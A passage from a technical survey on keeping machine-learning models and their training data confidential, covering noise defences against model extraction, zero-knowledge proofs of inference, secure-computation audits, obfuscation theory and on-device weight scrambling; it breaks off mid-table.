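Customers can ask a deployed model anything, so its provider can't calculate the noise for one known statistic. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) designed *ModelGuard* for models that return a probability for each possible label. It alters the probabilities to give someone trying to copy the model as little information as possible, while keeping the loss of accuracy within a limit. Earlier defences of this kind often failed when attackers knew about the alterations and tried to undo them. In the researchers' tests, ModelGuard resisted such attackers better than earlier defences and did less harm to the answers.

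*Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) presents a general framework for comparing attacks that steal models and defenses against them. It concludes that the pattern of the noise matters as well as its size, and that the best pattern depends on how the attacker queries the model and learns from the answers.

Repeating a query averages out most independent noise, but not an error that is the same every time. For example, an attacker might want to find the slope of a model whose output rises linearly with its one input, x, by sending 100 queries at x = −1 and 100 at x = 1. If the provider adds independent noise of about 0.1 to each answer, the attacker's estimate is typically off by only 0.007. If the provider instead adds 0.1 times x, each answer is still off by 0.1, and so is the slope estimate, however many queries the attacker sends. However, honest customers get the same consistent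 error. The provider also has to guess what the attacker wants to estimate, since an attacker who wanted only the output at x = 0 could average the answers and get it exactly right.

In a 2025 study on sharing models trained on confidential business data, Yang and colleagues protected properties of the training data by changing the model itself. They trained an attacker to infer a property from the model, adjusted the model to resist that attacker, let the attacker adapt, and repeated the process. In their tests, this protected the property better than earlier defences and kept the model more useful. Unlike a Pufferfish guarantee, the result covers only the attacks they trained against or tested, so a different attack might still reveal the property.

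### Properties that show up in every answer

Noise works worst on properties that affect every answer. If 10,000 different answers each shift by 0.02 depending on the bank's share, the company would need to add Laplace noise with a scale of 200 to every answer to keep the total ε at 1, although scores only run from 0 to 1. Less noise is needed if it is normally distributed, because the amount then grows with the square root of the number of answers, but with δ = 0.01 the standard deviation would still have to be about 6.2.

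The hidden width has the same weakness because every list of logits lies in the same subspace. Khilar added increasing amounts of independent noise to the logits of the width-64 toy model and tried to recover the width and the final layer. Without noise, the logits had a typical size of about 1.

| Size of noise | Estimated width | 64th singular value ÷ 65th | Typical error in recovered layer |
|---|---|---|---|
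| 0.0001 | 64 | 24,800 | 0.000003 |
| 0.001 | 64 | 2,490 | 0.000032 |
| 0.01 | 64 | 248 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 64 | 24.6 | 0.0029 |
| 1 | 64 | 2.56 | 0.036 |

Ten times as much noise made the error in the recovered layer about ten times as large. The estimate of the width never changed, even when the noise was as large as the logits. A provider could hardly sell answers that noisy, because the noise would often change which token had the highest logit.

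An outsider can still find the width because independent noise spreads over every direction in the space of logits, while the model's real output lies in a small fraction of them. In a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, if the total amounts of signal and noise were equal, each direction containing real output would have about 24 times as much signal as noise, on average. Some directions have much less signal than others, so a large model's exact width might be harder to find than the toy model's. But an outsider can collect more outputs until even a small gap between the singular values becomes clear.

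Noise hides the width better if it imitates extra width. Carlini and colleagues suggested adding columns to the output matrix W at right angles to the existing ones, and filling the matching entries of the hidden vector with random numbers. They made these additions large enough to look like real dimensions but too small to harm the answers much. In their demonstration, GPT-2 Small appeared to have a width of 1,024 instead of its actual 768.

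In the four-token toy model from earlier, which has a width of 2, the list (−1, −1, 1, 0) is at right angles to both columns of W. For each reply, the provider multiplies this list by a random number and adds the result to the logits. If the random number is 0.1, the first prompt's logits change from (1, 0, 1, 1) to (0.9, −0.1, 1.1, 1). An outsider who collects many replies will find three independent lists and conclude that the width is 3.

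An outsider who suspects a decoy can send the same prompt twice. If the random number is −0.2 the second time, the reply is (1.2, 0.2, 0.8, 1). Subtracting it from the first reply leaves (−0.3, −0.3, 0.3, 0), which contains only the decoy. Every such difference is a multiple of the same list, so the outsider learns that one of the three dimensions is fake. To prevent this, the provider could compute the random numbers from the prompt and a secret key, so the same prompt always gets the same decoy. The outsider would still learn that the real width is at most 3.

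## What can be proved about a model without showing it?

Noise and rounding make published facts about a model less accurate. A provider can instead use a zero-knowledge proof to prove an exact fact, such as "this model answers at least 900 of these 1,000 questions correctly", while keeping the model secret.

### How a proof works

The company from the earlier examples could prove that fact in four steps.

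1. The company combines its weights with secret random numbers to compute a short string, the commitment, and publishes it. The string doesn't reveal the weights, and the company can't find different weights that fit it.
2. The company and the auditor agree on the questions, the correct answers and the threshold of 900. They write the whole test as a circuit, a fixed sequence of simple operations that outputs 1 if the weights fit the commitment and the model passes.
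3. The company runs the circuit on its weights, records the intermediate values and uses them to compute a proof that the output is 1.
4. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment and the circuit, then accepts or rejects it.

If the company knew the questions before committing, it could train a model that answers them well and fails on everything else, like the one Luck and colleagues built.

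A zero-knowledge proof system must meet three conditions:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and the company follows the steps, the auditor accepts the proof.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, the auditor rejects the proof, except with a tiny probability.
- Zero knowledge: a simulator that knows the statement but not the weights can forge everything the auditor sees.

No commitment can both hide the weights from an auditor with unlimited computing power and stop a provider with unlimited computing power from changing them. If only one set of weights fits the commitment, such an auditor could find it by trying every possibility. If many sets fit equally well, the auditor learns nothing from the commitment, but such a provider could find a second set and switch to it. A provider that wants to protect its weights from adversaries with unlimited computing power needs the second kind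 of commitment, and auditors then have to assume that the provider's computing power is limited.

A short proof can cover billions of calculations because the company can turn a long list of numbers into a polynomial, which the auditor checks at a random point. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to check that the weights a company brings to an audit are the ones it committed to earlier.

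Suppose the weights are 3 and 5, and all arithmetic is modulo 101. The polynomial is 3B + 5B². After the company commits to it, the parties pick a random B. If B is 4, the polynomial equals 12 + 80 = 92. Publishing 92 would reveal something about the weights, so the company adds a secret random number that it also committed to. If that number is 30, the auditor sees 122 − 101 = 21. If the company had used the weights 3 and 6 in this calculation instead, the result would have been 37, and the company couldn't have proved that this matched its commitments.

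Two different pairs of weights give the same result for at most 2 of the 101 values of B, so a company that cheats would go undetected at most 2% of the time. Real systems use a far larger modulus, which makes that chance negligible. The secret number makes every result from 0 to 100 equally likely, so no one can learn anything about the weights from the 21.

### What the auditor still learns

The auditor sees the statement and the circuit. The circuit usually reveals the architecture, because it lists the operations the model performs, and its size limits how many weights the model can have. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a language model's answer one layer at a time. The prover publishes a commitment at every boundary between layers, so anyone can count the layers. A company could hide the model's exact width by using a circuit for a wider model and setting the extra weights to zero. But doubling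 the width makes most weight matrices four times as large, which slows the proof.

Each new statement also reveals something. Suppose the model's true score is 920 out of 1,000, and the company lets the auditor choose each threshold after seeing the previous result.

| Proof | Threshold | At or above it? | Scores still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | Yes | 500 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 750 | Yes | 750 to 1,000 |
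| 3 | 875 | Yes | 875 to 1,000 |
| 4 | 938 | No | 875 to 937 |
| 5 | 906 | Yes | 906 to 937 |
| 6 | 922 | No | 906 to 921 |
| 7 | 914 | Yes | 914 to 921 |
| 8 | 918 | Yes | 918 to 921 |
| 9 | 920 | Yes | 920 or 921 |
| 10 | 921 | No | 920 |

There are 1,001 possible scores, and each result rules out about half of those that remain, so ten proofs are always enough (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Each proof reveals only one yes or no, as intended, but the company permitted ten statements that together determine the exact score. Refusing to prove anything when the score is below the threshold wouldn't help, because the auditor would treat a refusal as a no.

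The ten thresholds would reveal much less if the auditor had to name them all in advance. Evenly spaced thresholds would divide the 1,001 possible scores into 11 groups of 91, and the auditor would learn only which group the score is in. But even one threshold can reveal too much. In an earlier example, the model scored 0.92 on loan questions if the bank's share of the training data was large and 0.90 if it was small, so a proof that the score is above 0.91 would reveal that the share is large.

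### Audits on secret shares

Some audits need secrets from several parties, such as one company's model and several banks' training data. Secure multiparty computation lets a group of computers calculate a result from secret shares of the data without any of them seeing the data.

Suppose two computers hold shares that add up to the secrets 7 and 5, modulo 10. The first computer holds 3 and 9, and the second holds 4 and 6. Each adds its own two shares modulo 10, which gives 2 and 0. Those add up to 2, the last digit of 7 + 5 = 12, although neither computer has seen the 7 or the 5. To multiply secrets, the computers have to exchange messages, which makes the method slow for neural networks.

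Lycklama and colleagues built an audit system, Arc, on this method. One of their examples is a group of banks that train a model together to assess creditworthiness. If a customer later questions a decision, the banks could submit different data from what they trained on, or the model's owner could submit a different model. Arc therefore gives the customer a receipt with each decision. The receipt contains commitments to the training data, the model, the customer's details and the decision, together with signatures or proofs that link them. During the audit, the computers check everyone's inputs against the receipt and identify any party whose input doesn't match.

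The customer can then ask, for example, whether slightly different details would have changed the decision, or which bank's data influenced it most. Arc hides everything except the audit's result, but the result can itself reveal information. Naming the bank whose data mattered most reveals less than naming individual training records. Arc accepts only questions from an approved list, and only about decisions the customer received.

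The Arc paper compares Arc's commitments with two older kinds on BERT, a language model with 85 million parameters. Training BERT on 2,500 examples using secret shares took 5.4 days, not counting the time for commitments.

| Type of commitment | Extra training time | Size of a customer's receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Arc | 11 minutes | 720 bytes |
| Hash function | 1.1 days | 608 bytes |
| Separate commitment for each number | 16 weeks | 11 GB |

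Some of these times are extrapolations from shorter runs. The figures also assume a fast local network and computers that follow the protocol. Arc's checks add little time, but 5.4 days is long for such a small model, and leading models have thousands of times as many parameters.

### Proving what a model was trained on

Duddu and colleagues use secure computation to check properties of training data, such as the percentage of records that describe women. The provider splits its data into secret shares and sends them to two servers run by separate companies. The servers check the percentage and then train the model on the same shares. If the provider did the training itself, it could submit a balanced dataset for the check and train on a different one.

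The servers exchanged only about 0.01 GB of data to check the percentage. During training, they exchanged 229 to 1,438 GB over 1,081 to 2,110 seconds, although the networks had only a few small layers.

The two servers must not combine what they hold, or they could reconstruct the data. The provider can't act as one of the servers, because the result of the check is a single bit split into two shares, and a provider that held one share could flip that share to turn a fail into a pass.

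The faster check, which estimates the percentage from the model's weights, works well only at the extremes. With false acceptances limited to 5%, it correctly accepted every model trained on census data with no women or only women. It accepted only 14% of the models trained on data that was about half women, so the rest would have needed the slow check. Providers could also defeat an early version by slightly altering the first layer of weights, which raised false acceptances to 100% on one dataset. Retraining the check on altered weights reduced this to zero, but on the census data false acceptances stayed as high as 35% for some percentages.

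In both checks, the verifier receives the model's weights, which could reveal other properties of the training data. Duddu and colleagues consider this acceptable because they trust a regulator not to look for those properties. A provider that wants to protect the bank's share might not want to trust the regulator.

### Trusted hardware

An auditor can also run its test inside trusted hardware, a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. The company loads its encrypted weights, and the program tests the model. The processor then signs the result together with fingerprints of the program, the weights and the test questions, so the auditor can check that the company changed none of them.

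This attested audit runs at close to normal speed because the processor calculates with the actual weights. But the auditor and the company must both trust the processor's manufacturer, and anyone who breaks into the processor could steal the weights or forge results. Duddu and colleagues decided against trusted hardware because every provider and verifier might need it.

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure multiparty computation | Trusted hardware |
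|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what to trust | The cryptography and the software | Also that enough of the computers don't collude | The manufacturer and the chip |
| Main cost | Computing the proof | Exchanging data between computers | Special processors |
| What leaks by design | The statement and the circuit | The result and the size of the inputs | The result and the signed fingerprints |
| Other possible leaks | How long the proof took | Everything, if the computers collude | Timing and patterns of memory use |

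### How large a model can a proof cover?

Proofs of what a model computed have become much faster. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) reports that zkGPT, a 2025 system, took about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor to prove a computation by GPT-2, whose smallest version has about 0.1 billion parameters. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured another system, DeepProve, on a larger version of GPT-2. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, a 2024 system, on one of Meta's Llama models.

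| System | Model | Parameters | Text covered | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 0.8 billion | 16 tokens | 526 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Largest model tested | 13 billion | 512 tokens | 131 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion | 24 passages of 1,024 tokens | About 220 seconds |

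The times aren't directly comparable because the systems ran on different hardware and proved different things. The zkLLMPoT time also excludes committing to the weights, which took another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model.

FlashProve, which Solberg describes as a concurrent system from Anthropic, covers by far the largest model, Llama 4 Maverick, and hides its weights. The model uses only about 16 billion of its parameters per token, which makes the proof easier. By default, each proof checks only the model's top choice for one token after a passage of text, which would be enough for a multiple-choice question. At FlashProve's speed of 111 tokens per second on one graphics processor, a provider could prove the answers to 1,000 questions in under three hours, even if each question filled a whole passage. But the auditor would see every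 answer. To reveal only whether the score is above 900, the provider would also have to hide the answers and prove the number of correct ones.

Sable is not zero-knowledge, because each proof reveals some values from the computation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public. Even without zero-knowledge, a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, although Solberg puts the cost at only 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens.

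Zero-knowledge systems can have limits too. FlashProve's commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. Song avoids such a limit by hiding the weights with fresh random numbers in every proof, but the provider has to store about 32 bytes per parameter, or about 13 terabytes for a model with 400 billion parameters.

Proofs can be far faster if the provider is willing to reveal more. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a protocol in which the provider commits to every intermediate value and then reveals only those along one path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12.44 milliseconds. But the provider also has to reveal the weights along the path, so the protocol would poorly suit a company that wants to keep its weights secret.

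### Is the audited model the one customers use?

A proof that a committed model scores above 900 doesn't establish which model the company runs behind its API. The company could pass the audit with its best model and then serve a smaller one.

Proofs of inference close this gap by linking each answer to the commitment. In Solberg's notation, the provider proves that

y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the answer, x is the prompt, W is the set of weights behind the published commitment, and r is a random seed that the provider didn't choose. The seed matters because language models often pick their next token partly at random, so a provider that controlled it could try many seeds and send whichever answer it liked. In *NanoZK*, the customer's software first checks that the commitment belongs to the announced model. If the audit used the same commitment, its result applies to the model that produced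 the answer.

A proof may still leave out part of the answer. FlashProve doesn't check random choices, and its proof still passes if a provider cuts an answer short. A Sable proof covers every token, the random choices and the rule for when to stop.

The provider must also serve exactly the function it proves. Language models normally use rounded decimals, and the rounding can change with the processor or with how many requests it handles at once. Sable needs whole-number arithmetic that gives the same result every time, so the provider must convert the model first. In Solberg's tests, the converted version of Qwen2.5-32B gave the same most likely token as the original in 86.3% of cases. An auditor should test the converted model, because the original might score differently.

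Trusted hardware can show customers that the model answering them is the one that was audited, with much less overhead. The processor that runs the model signs a fingerprint of the weights and program it has loaded, and customers compare it with the fingerprint from the audit. The customer's software must also check that its connection ends inside that processor. Otherwise, the provider could show a genuine signed fingerprint from one machine and answer from another.

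### What a secure protocol's output reveals

Even a perfect protocol does not limit what its output reveals. *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko, 2020) considers two parties, such as banks, that train a model on their combined records. It assumes flawless secure computation, so each party sees only its own data and the finished model's answers. It then tests whether one party can work out the make-up of the other's data.

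The attacking party first trains 100 practice models on its own records combined with other data whose make-up it knows. It sends the same set of up to 1,000 records to every practice model and trains a classifier to infer the make-up of the data from the answers. Finally, it sends those records to the real model and gives the answers to the classifier. One census model gives a probability for each of four education levels, so 1,000 records produce 4,000 probabilities.

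In the main tests, either a third or two-thirds of the other party's records had a certain value of the hidden attribute, and the attacker had to say which. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the model predicts | Hidden attribute | Attacker's accuracy | Accuracy if the attribute is deleted before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education level | Income | 98% | 96% |
| Education level | Gender | 83% | 81% |
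| Whether a product's reviews are good | Type of product | 86% | 72% |
| Local crime rate | Income | 78% | 60% |
| Whether a patient stays in hospital | Gender | 61% | 59% |

Deleting the attribute often made little difference. Income, for example, is correlated with occupation and age, which stayed in the data. The attacker could also make finer distinctions. When the proportion for gender could be 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, the attacker picked the right one 44% to 59% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

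These attackers had the advantage of knowing which proportions were possible and, in most of the tests, of having thousands of similar records to train on. The researchers also expect the attack to be harder with more than two parties, since the attacker would have to work out whose data caused the pattern. But in tests with an artificial attribute, outsiders who could only query the model generally did at least as well as attackers who had contributed training data, so a company that trains a model alone and sells access to it faces the same problem.

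A more secure protocol wouldn't stop the attack, because the attack uses only the model's answers. The parties would have to change the answers or restrict access to them. A limit on queries would have to be strict, because on the product data the attack still worked well when the number of queries was cut from 1,000 to 200.

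## Can a released copy give only its answers?

Some customers want to run a model on their own machines, perhaps because their data is too sensitive to send to an API. The provider then has to hand over the whole program, but it could obfuscate the program first to hide everything except its answers. Ideally, a customer with the copy would learn no more than a customer with unlimited use of the API.

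### The black-box standard

In 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, turned this ideal into a definition called virtual black-box obfuscation. An obfuscator O turns a program C into a program O(C) that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger. For every efficient adversary A that studies O(C) and then answers yes (1) or no (0), there must be an efficient simulator S such that, for every program C,

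Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] ≈ Pr[S^C = 1]

S^C means that the simulator is given C's size and can query C, but has no access to its code. The symbol ≈ means that the difference is negligible, shrinking faster than one over any polynomial in the program's size. In effect, an efficient adversary can work out nothing from the released copy that it couldn't work out from queries alone.

The adversary outputs only a yes or a no because a definition that let it output a whole program would be impossible to meet for some functions. Anyone who has O(C) can output O(C) itself, which is a working program. If the function is hard to learn from examples, nobody can produce a working program from queries alone.

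### A property that every copy reveals

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can meet even the yes-or-no standard for all programs. Their theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptography depends on this assumption. If it holds, there is a family of efficiently computable functions and a yes-or-no property π such that:

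- An efficient algorithm can compute π(f) from any program that computes f, for every f in the family.
- If f is picked at random from the family, no efficient algorithm that can only query f can guess π(f) more than negligibly better than a coin toss.

An obfuscator can't hide π, because its output is still a program that computes f. This holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time, or if it is allowed rare mistakes, so that the copy gives the right answer to each input only with high probability.

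The proof uses two small programs, a vault and a checker. Both contain the same two secrets, α and β, which are long random strings.

- The vault returns β if its input is α, and 0 for any other input.
- The checker takes a program as its input and runs it on α. It returns 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise.

The provider releases them as one program, with a switch that selects which one runs. Half the time, at random, the provider replaces the vault with a dummy that always returns 0. The property π is whether the vault is real.

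| Test | Real vault | Dummy |
|---|---|---|
| Send the vault any input except α | 0 | 0 |
| Give the checker the vault's code | 1 | 0 |

A customer who has the copy can run the checker on the vault and learn π immediately. This works however thoroughly the provider scrambled the code, because the scrambled vault still returns β on input α, and the scrambled checker still tests for that.

A customer who can only send queries has no vault code to give the checker. They can guess α, or write programs for the checker in the hope that one outputs β. If both secrets are 128 bits long, each attempt has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of success. A billion attempts a second for the age of the universe would have a total chance of about one in a trillion.

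The argument needs an extra step for programs that accept only fixed-length inputs, because the obfuscated vault may be too long to fit into the checker. Barak and colleagues redesigned the checker to give out α in encrypted form, perform single logical operations on encrypted bits, and test whether an encrypted result equals β. A customer with the vault's code can then run that code on the encrypted α, one operation at a time. The same operations don't reveal α to a customer without the code, who has no program to run on it and can't decrypt it. The theorem assumes one-way functions because the checker relies on this encryption.

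In the full version of the paper, Barak and colleagues (2010) describe programs that are even harder to protect. Any efficient program with the same behaviour is enough to reconstruct the original source code, but someone who can only query the program can't tell a certain bit of that code from a coin toss.

### What follows for real models

Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and nobody builds a language model around a vault and a checker. Their theorem rules out an obfuscation method that works for every program, but it doesn't show that any particular trained model is impossible to obfuscate. A provider would therefore need a separate proof that its obfuscator protects its own kind of model.

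The problem remains even if the obfuscator only has to handle simple programs. If factoring large numbers is hard, as most experts believe, a version of the counterexample fits into a shallow circuit of threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1, much like a simple artificial neuron.

Some very narrow kinds of program can be obfuscated. *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, by Goldwasser and Rothblum, describes a method for a program that checks a password p. The program stores R(p) instead of the password, where R is a public function that behaves as if its outputs were random. When someone enters x, the program checks whether R(x) equals R(p). A customer who reads the code sees only R(p) and can use it only to test guesses. But a language model does far more than recognise one input. In 2014, *One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation*, by Komargodski, Moran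 and colleagues, still described black-box obfuscation for restricted families of functions as a major open problem.

Meeting the black-box standard may also protect little. Suppose a model predicts rent as a + b × (floor area). Two queries reveal a and b, so the plain code reveals nothing more than queries would and already meets the standard. A whole language model is much harder to learn from queries, but queries can still reveal some of its properties. Even a perfectly obfuscated copy would reveal the hidden width through its logits, and its answers could reveal the make-up of its training data.

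### Two weaker guarantees

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker guarantee, indistinguishability obfuscation. For any two programs C₁ and C₂ of the same size that compute the same function,

O(C₁) ≈ O(C₂)

Here ≈ means that no efficient test can determine which of the two programs the provider started from. If one program is smaller, the provider can first pad it with operations that do nothing.

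For example, an indistinguishability obfuscator would hide whether the provider started from Khilar's network with two extra neurons that cancel out or from the original network padded to the same size. It would also hide which of two equivalent rotations of the weights the provider used.

Goldwasser and Rothblum's best-possible obfuscation requires that anything an adversary can efficiently learn from the released copy, it could also efficiently learn from any other program of similar size that computes the same function. The copy may still reveal a great deal, as long as every such program reveals at least as much.

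Goldwasser and Rothblum proved that the two guarantees are equivalent if the obfuscator is efficient. One direction holds because a customer who has another program with the same size and function can run the obfuscator on it. By indistinguishability, the result is as informative as the provider's copy, so the customer could have learned everything in the copy from the other program.

A small loan model shows how little this can hide. The model is a flowchart that asks about each fact at most once, in a fixed order:

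- If the applicant's income is high, approve the loan.
- If it is low, ask whether the applicant has a guarantor. If so, reject the loan. If not, also reject the loan.

The question about the guarantor doesn't affect the flowchart's answers. For flowcharts of this kind, a computer can efficiently find the smallest one that gives the same answers, which here is "approve if income is high". Publishing that smallest flowchart is best-possible obfuscation. It perfectly hides whether the original included the guarantor question, even from an adversary with unlimited computing power, but anyone can read the rule for approving loans.

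Neither guarantee hides a difference in behaviour. A model trained with the bank's records and one trained without them will almost certainly answer some prompts differently, so they are not equivalent programs, and the definition does not require their obfuscated copies to look alike. The property π also remains exposed, because every program that computes the function reveals it.

For more complicated programs, these guarantees probably can't cover adversaries with unlimited computing power. Goldwasser and Rothblum studied formulas that combine many simple conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables. If an efficient obfuscator could give these formulas statistical indistinguishability, which holds however long the test runs, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The hierarchy ranks problems by difficulty, and most theorists believe it has infinitely many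 distinct levels. An obfuscator with unlimited computing power could avoid this obstacle by always publishing the first equivalent program in some fixed order, but no provider has that much computing power.

Researchers proposed the first candidate indistinguishability obfuscator for all programs in 2013, according to Komargodski and colleagues. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai published a construction based on better-studied assumptions about which problems are hard. As of 2026, general obfuscation is still a theoretical tool and far too slow for a language model, so companies that want to protect models on users' devices have to rely on simpler methods.

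### A key for each permitted function

Functional encryption lets the owner of some data encrypt it once and then issue keys that each let the holder compute one function of it. Someone with the key for a function f can compute f(x) from the encryption of x and should learn nothing else about x. Boneh, Sahai and Waters gave a general definition in 2011.

The company could treat its model as the data. It would publish the encrypted model and give an auditor a key for the model's score on 1,000 specific questions. The auditor could calculate the 92% without the company's help and without seeing the weights. A customer could buy a key for the answer to one prompt. Every customer would have the encrypted model, but the company would again control the number of answers because it could count the keys it issued.

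Several keys together can still reveal too much. Suppose the secret data is three numbers and each key lets a customer compute one weighted sum of them. Three customers with suitably different weights could pool their results and solve for all three numbers.

Agrawal, Gorbunov, Vaikuntanathan and Wee proved in 2013 that no functional encryption scheme can meet the simulation standard for all functions if there is no limit on the number of keys. Under this standard, a simulator given only the permitted results must be able to forge an encrypted model that looks genuine.

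Suppose an encrypted model is 1,000 bits long, and customers who work together have 2,000 keys. Each key produces one bit that looks random to anyone who doesn't know the model. The simulator must forge 1,000 bits that give the right result with all 2,000 keys. There are only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible forgeries but 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of results, so almost none of the patterns has a forgery that fits it. The real results follow from a much shorter secret, so they aren't truly random. But an efficient simulator can't distinguish them from random bits, so if it worked for the real results, it would also have to work for random ones.

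A provider can avoid this problem by fixing the maximum number of keys in advance and making the encrypted model long enough. Boneh, Sahai and Waters found a similar obstacle when the owner encrypts many items before issuing a key, because one short key would have to make every forgery decrypt to the right answer.

Schemes without a limit on keys can aim for indistinguishability instead, which means customers can't tell apart two models that give the same results for every key they hold. This standard has the weakness described earlier, that an API could print all its weights and still pass. Komargodski and colleagues list functional encryption for general functions among the applications of indistinguishability obfuscation, and schemes built that way are just as impractical.

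### Scrambled weights on a user's device

Many phones and laptops contain trusted hardware that could run a model without showing it to the device's owner, but this hardware is slow and has little memory. A common compromise is to keep the lighter computations inside the trusted hardware and send the large matrix multiplications to the device's ordinary graphics processor, with the weights scrambled.

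The trusted hardware could, for practical purposes, completely hide a weight matrix W by adding a matrix R of random numbers large enough to mask it. The graphics processor would multiply the input X by W + R, and the trusted hardware would subtract XR from the result to get XW. But calculating XR takes as much work as calculating XW, so this method saves the trusted hardware no work.

Designers have therefore used cheaper kinds of scrambling. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found that seven published schemes use only four operations, alone or in combination:

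- shuffling the columns of a weight matrix
- multiplying each column by a number
- changing a small fraction of the entries
- adding a matrix whose columns all lie in a few directions

They proved that any efficient combination of these operations has the form

(W + S + L) D Π

where S changes a few entries, L adds the matrix with few directions, D multiplies the columns and Π shuffles them. The formula let them look for a weakness in all the schemes at once.

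They found that the original columns mostly keep their directions. Doubling the column (3, 4) gives (6, 8), which points the same way, and shuffling changes only a column's position. Changing a few entries in a long column barely changes its direction. The matrix L can affect only a few of the hundreds of directions in which a column can point, so the rest of the column is exposed.

This helps an attacker because companies often make their models by fine-tuning a public one, which changes the weights only slightly. An attacker who recognises the public model can compare its columns with the scrambled ones. Zhou and colleagues combined this comparison with training on at most 1% as much data as the company had used for the task. They tested the attack on models with 86 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

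| What the attacker starts from | Average accuracy of the attacker's model |
|---|---|
| Unprotected weights | 91.1% |
| Weights recovered from one of five published schemes | 90.3% to 90.6% |
| Weights recovered from all four operations combined | 90.0% |
| The public model alone | 62.5% |
| Scrambled weights, used as they are | About 40% |

The scrambled weights are useless to an attacker who runs them as they are, which may explain why the schemes seemed safe. Their designers had also tested them against only a few obvious ways of undoing the scrambling. Some schemes change their masks regularly to limit what an attacker can collect, but in these experiments the changes helped the attacker, who could compare several scrambled versions of the same weights.

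Zhou and colleagues measured whether the attacker's model performed as well as the original, not whether its weights were identical. The attack relies partly on comparison with a public model, so a model that a company trained from scratch might be harder to recover.

They then designed a stronger scheme that also mixes columns with one another and rows with one another. It took about as long to run as the strongest earlier scheme and reduced the attacker's average accuracy to 62.2%, about the same as starting from the public model. But they tested it only against the existing attack, without adapting that attack to the new scheme, and they don't claim it is secure in general.

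### Can scrambling leak nothing?

*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) mixes the weights more thoroughly and makes a much stronger claim. It multiplies each weight matrix on both sides by random matrices, chosen so that the masks of neighbouring layers cancel. The trusted hardware masks the user's input at the start and unmasks the result at the end, while the graphics processor does everything in between.

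A toy layer with two inputs and two outputs shows how the cancelling works. The input x is (1, 2), and the rows of W are (3, 1) and (0, 2). The mask Q₀ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and Q₁ has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1).

| | Without masks | With masks |
|---|---|---|
| Input | x = (1, 2) | xQ₀ = (1, 3) |
| Weights | W, with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2) | Q₀⁻¹WQ₁, with rows (5, −1) and (2, 2) |
| Output | xW = (3, 5) | xWQ₁ = (11, 5) |

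The graphics processor has access only to the right-hand column. The trusted hardware holds Q₁, so it can turn (11, 5) back into (3, 5). In the full system, the next layer's weights begin with Q₁⁻¹, so the numbers stay masked until the last layer. The trusted hardware also combines each user input with fresh random numbers. Otherwise, a user could choose inputs that helped to work out the masks.

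Some layers can't work on mixed numbers. ReLU, a common step in neural networks, replaces every negative number with zero, and mixing the numbers first would change which are negative. Amulet therefore converts the mixed numbers into a larger table that contains the true values in random order, each multiplied by several random positive numbers. ReLU works correctly on this table because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a value's sign. Amulet then restores the earlier masks.

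On a laptop, the protected models took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to answer as unprotected ones, but they ran 8 to 9 times as fast as models kept entirely inside the trusted hardware. The models ranged from small image classifiers to versions of GPT-2. Masking could also make the files much larger. One image model grew from 223 MB to 677 MB.

Mao and colleagues claim that everything the graphics processor sees has zero mutual information with the original weights, and also with the values that enter each ReLU step. That would be perfect secrecy, even against an unbounded adversary. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because the masks leave some facts unchanged:

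- Masking a matrix never changes its rank, the number of columns that aren't combinations of the others. If one column of W is twice another, the masked matrix also has a lower rank than usual.
- The table for ReLU contains the same proportion of negative numbers as the true values, and anyone who controls the graphics processor can count them.
- A masked weight matrix has the same shape as the original, so an observer can read off the hidden width.

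These facts don't show that anyone can recover W, and they may be of little use to someone who wants to steal the weights. Zhou and colleagues didn't test Amulet, and its masks mix the columns that their attack relies on. But a company could not use Amulet to hide its model's width. Mao and colleagues also don't try to stop attacks that use only the model's answers, although the trusted hardware limits these attacks somewhat by returning only the final result, such as a label, without the scores behind it.

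Newer data-centre graphics processors can act as trusted hardware themselves, which avoids the need to scramble weights. Zhou and colleagues note that many ordinary devices don't have such processors yet. Both studies assume the trusted hardware works as intended and doesn't leak information through timing or patterns of memory use.

### Copies that need permission

Another approach is to release a copy that works only with the owner's permission. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, propose models that customers run on their own machines but that give poor answers without a valid token from the owner. For each input, the customer sends the owner a fingerprint, which needn't reveal the input itself, and gets back a token that works only for that input. The owner could then charge for each answer or refuse permission for some uses.

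The simplest version would check the token and then run the model. A customer who has the code can delete the check, so it has to be tied into the model's calculations closely enough that removing it ruins the model. Cheng and colleagues compare several ways of doing this.

| Method | Weakness |
|---|---|
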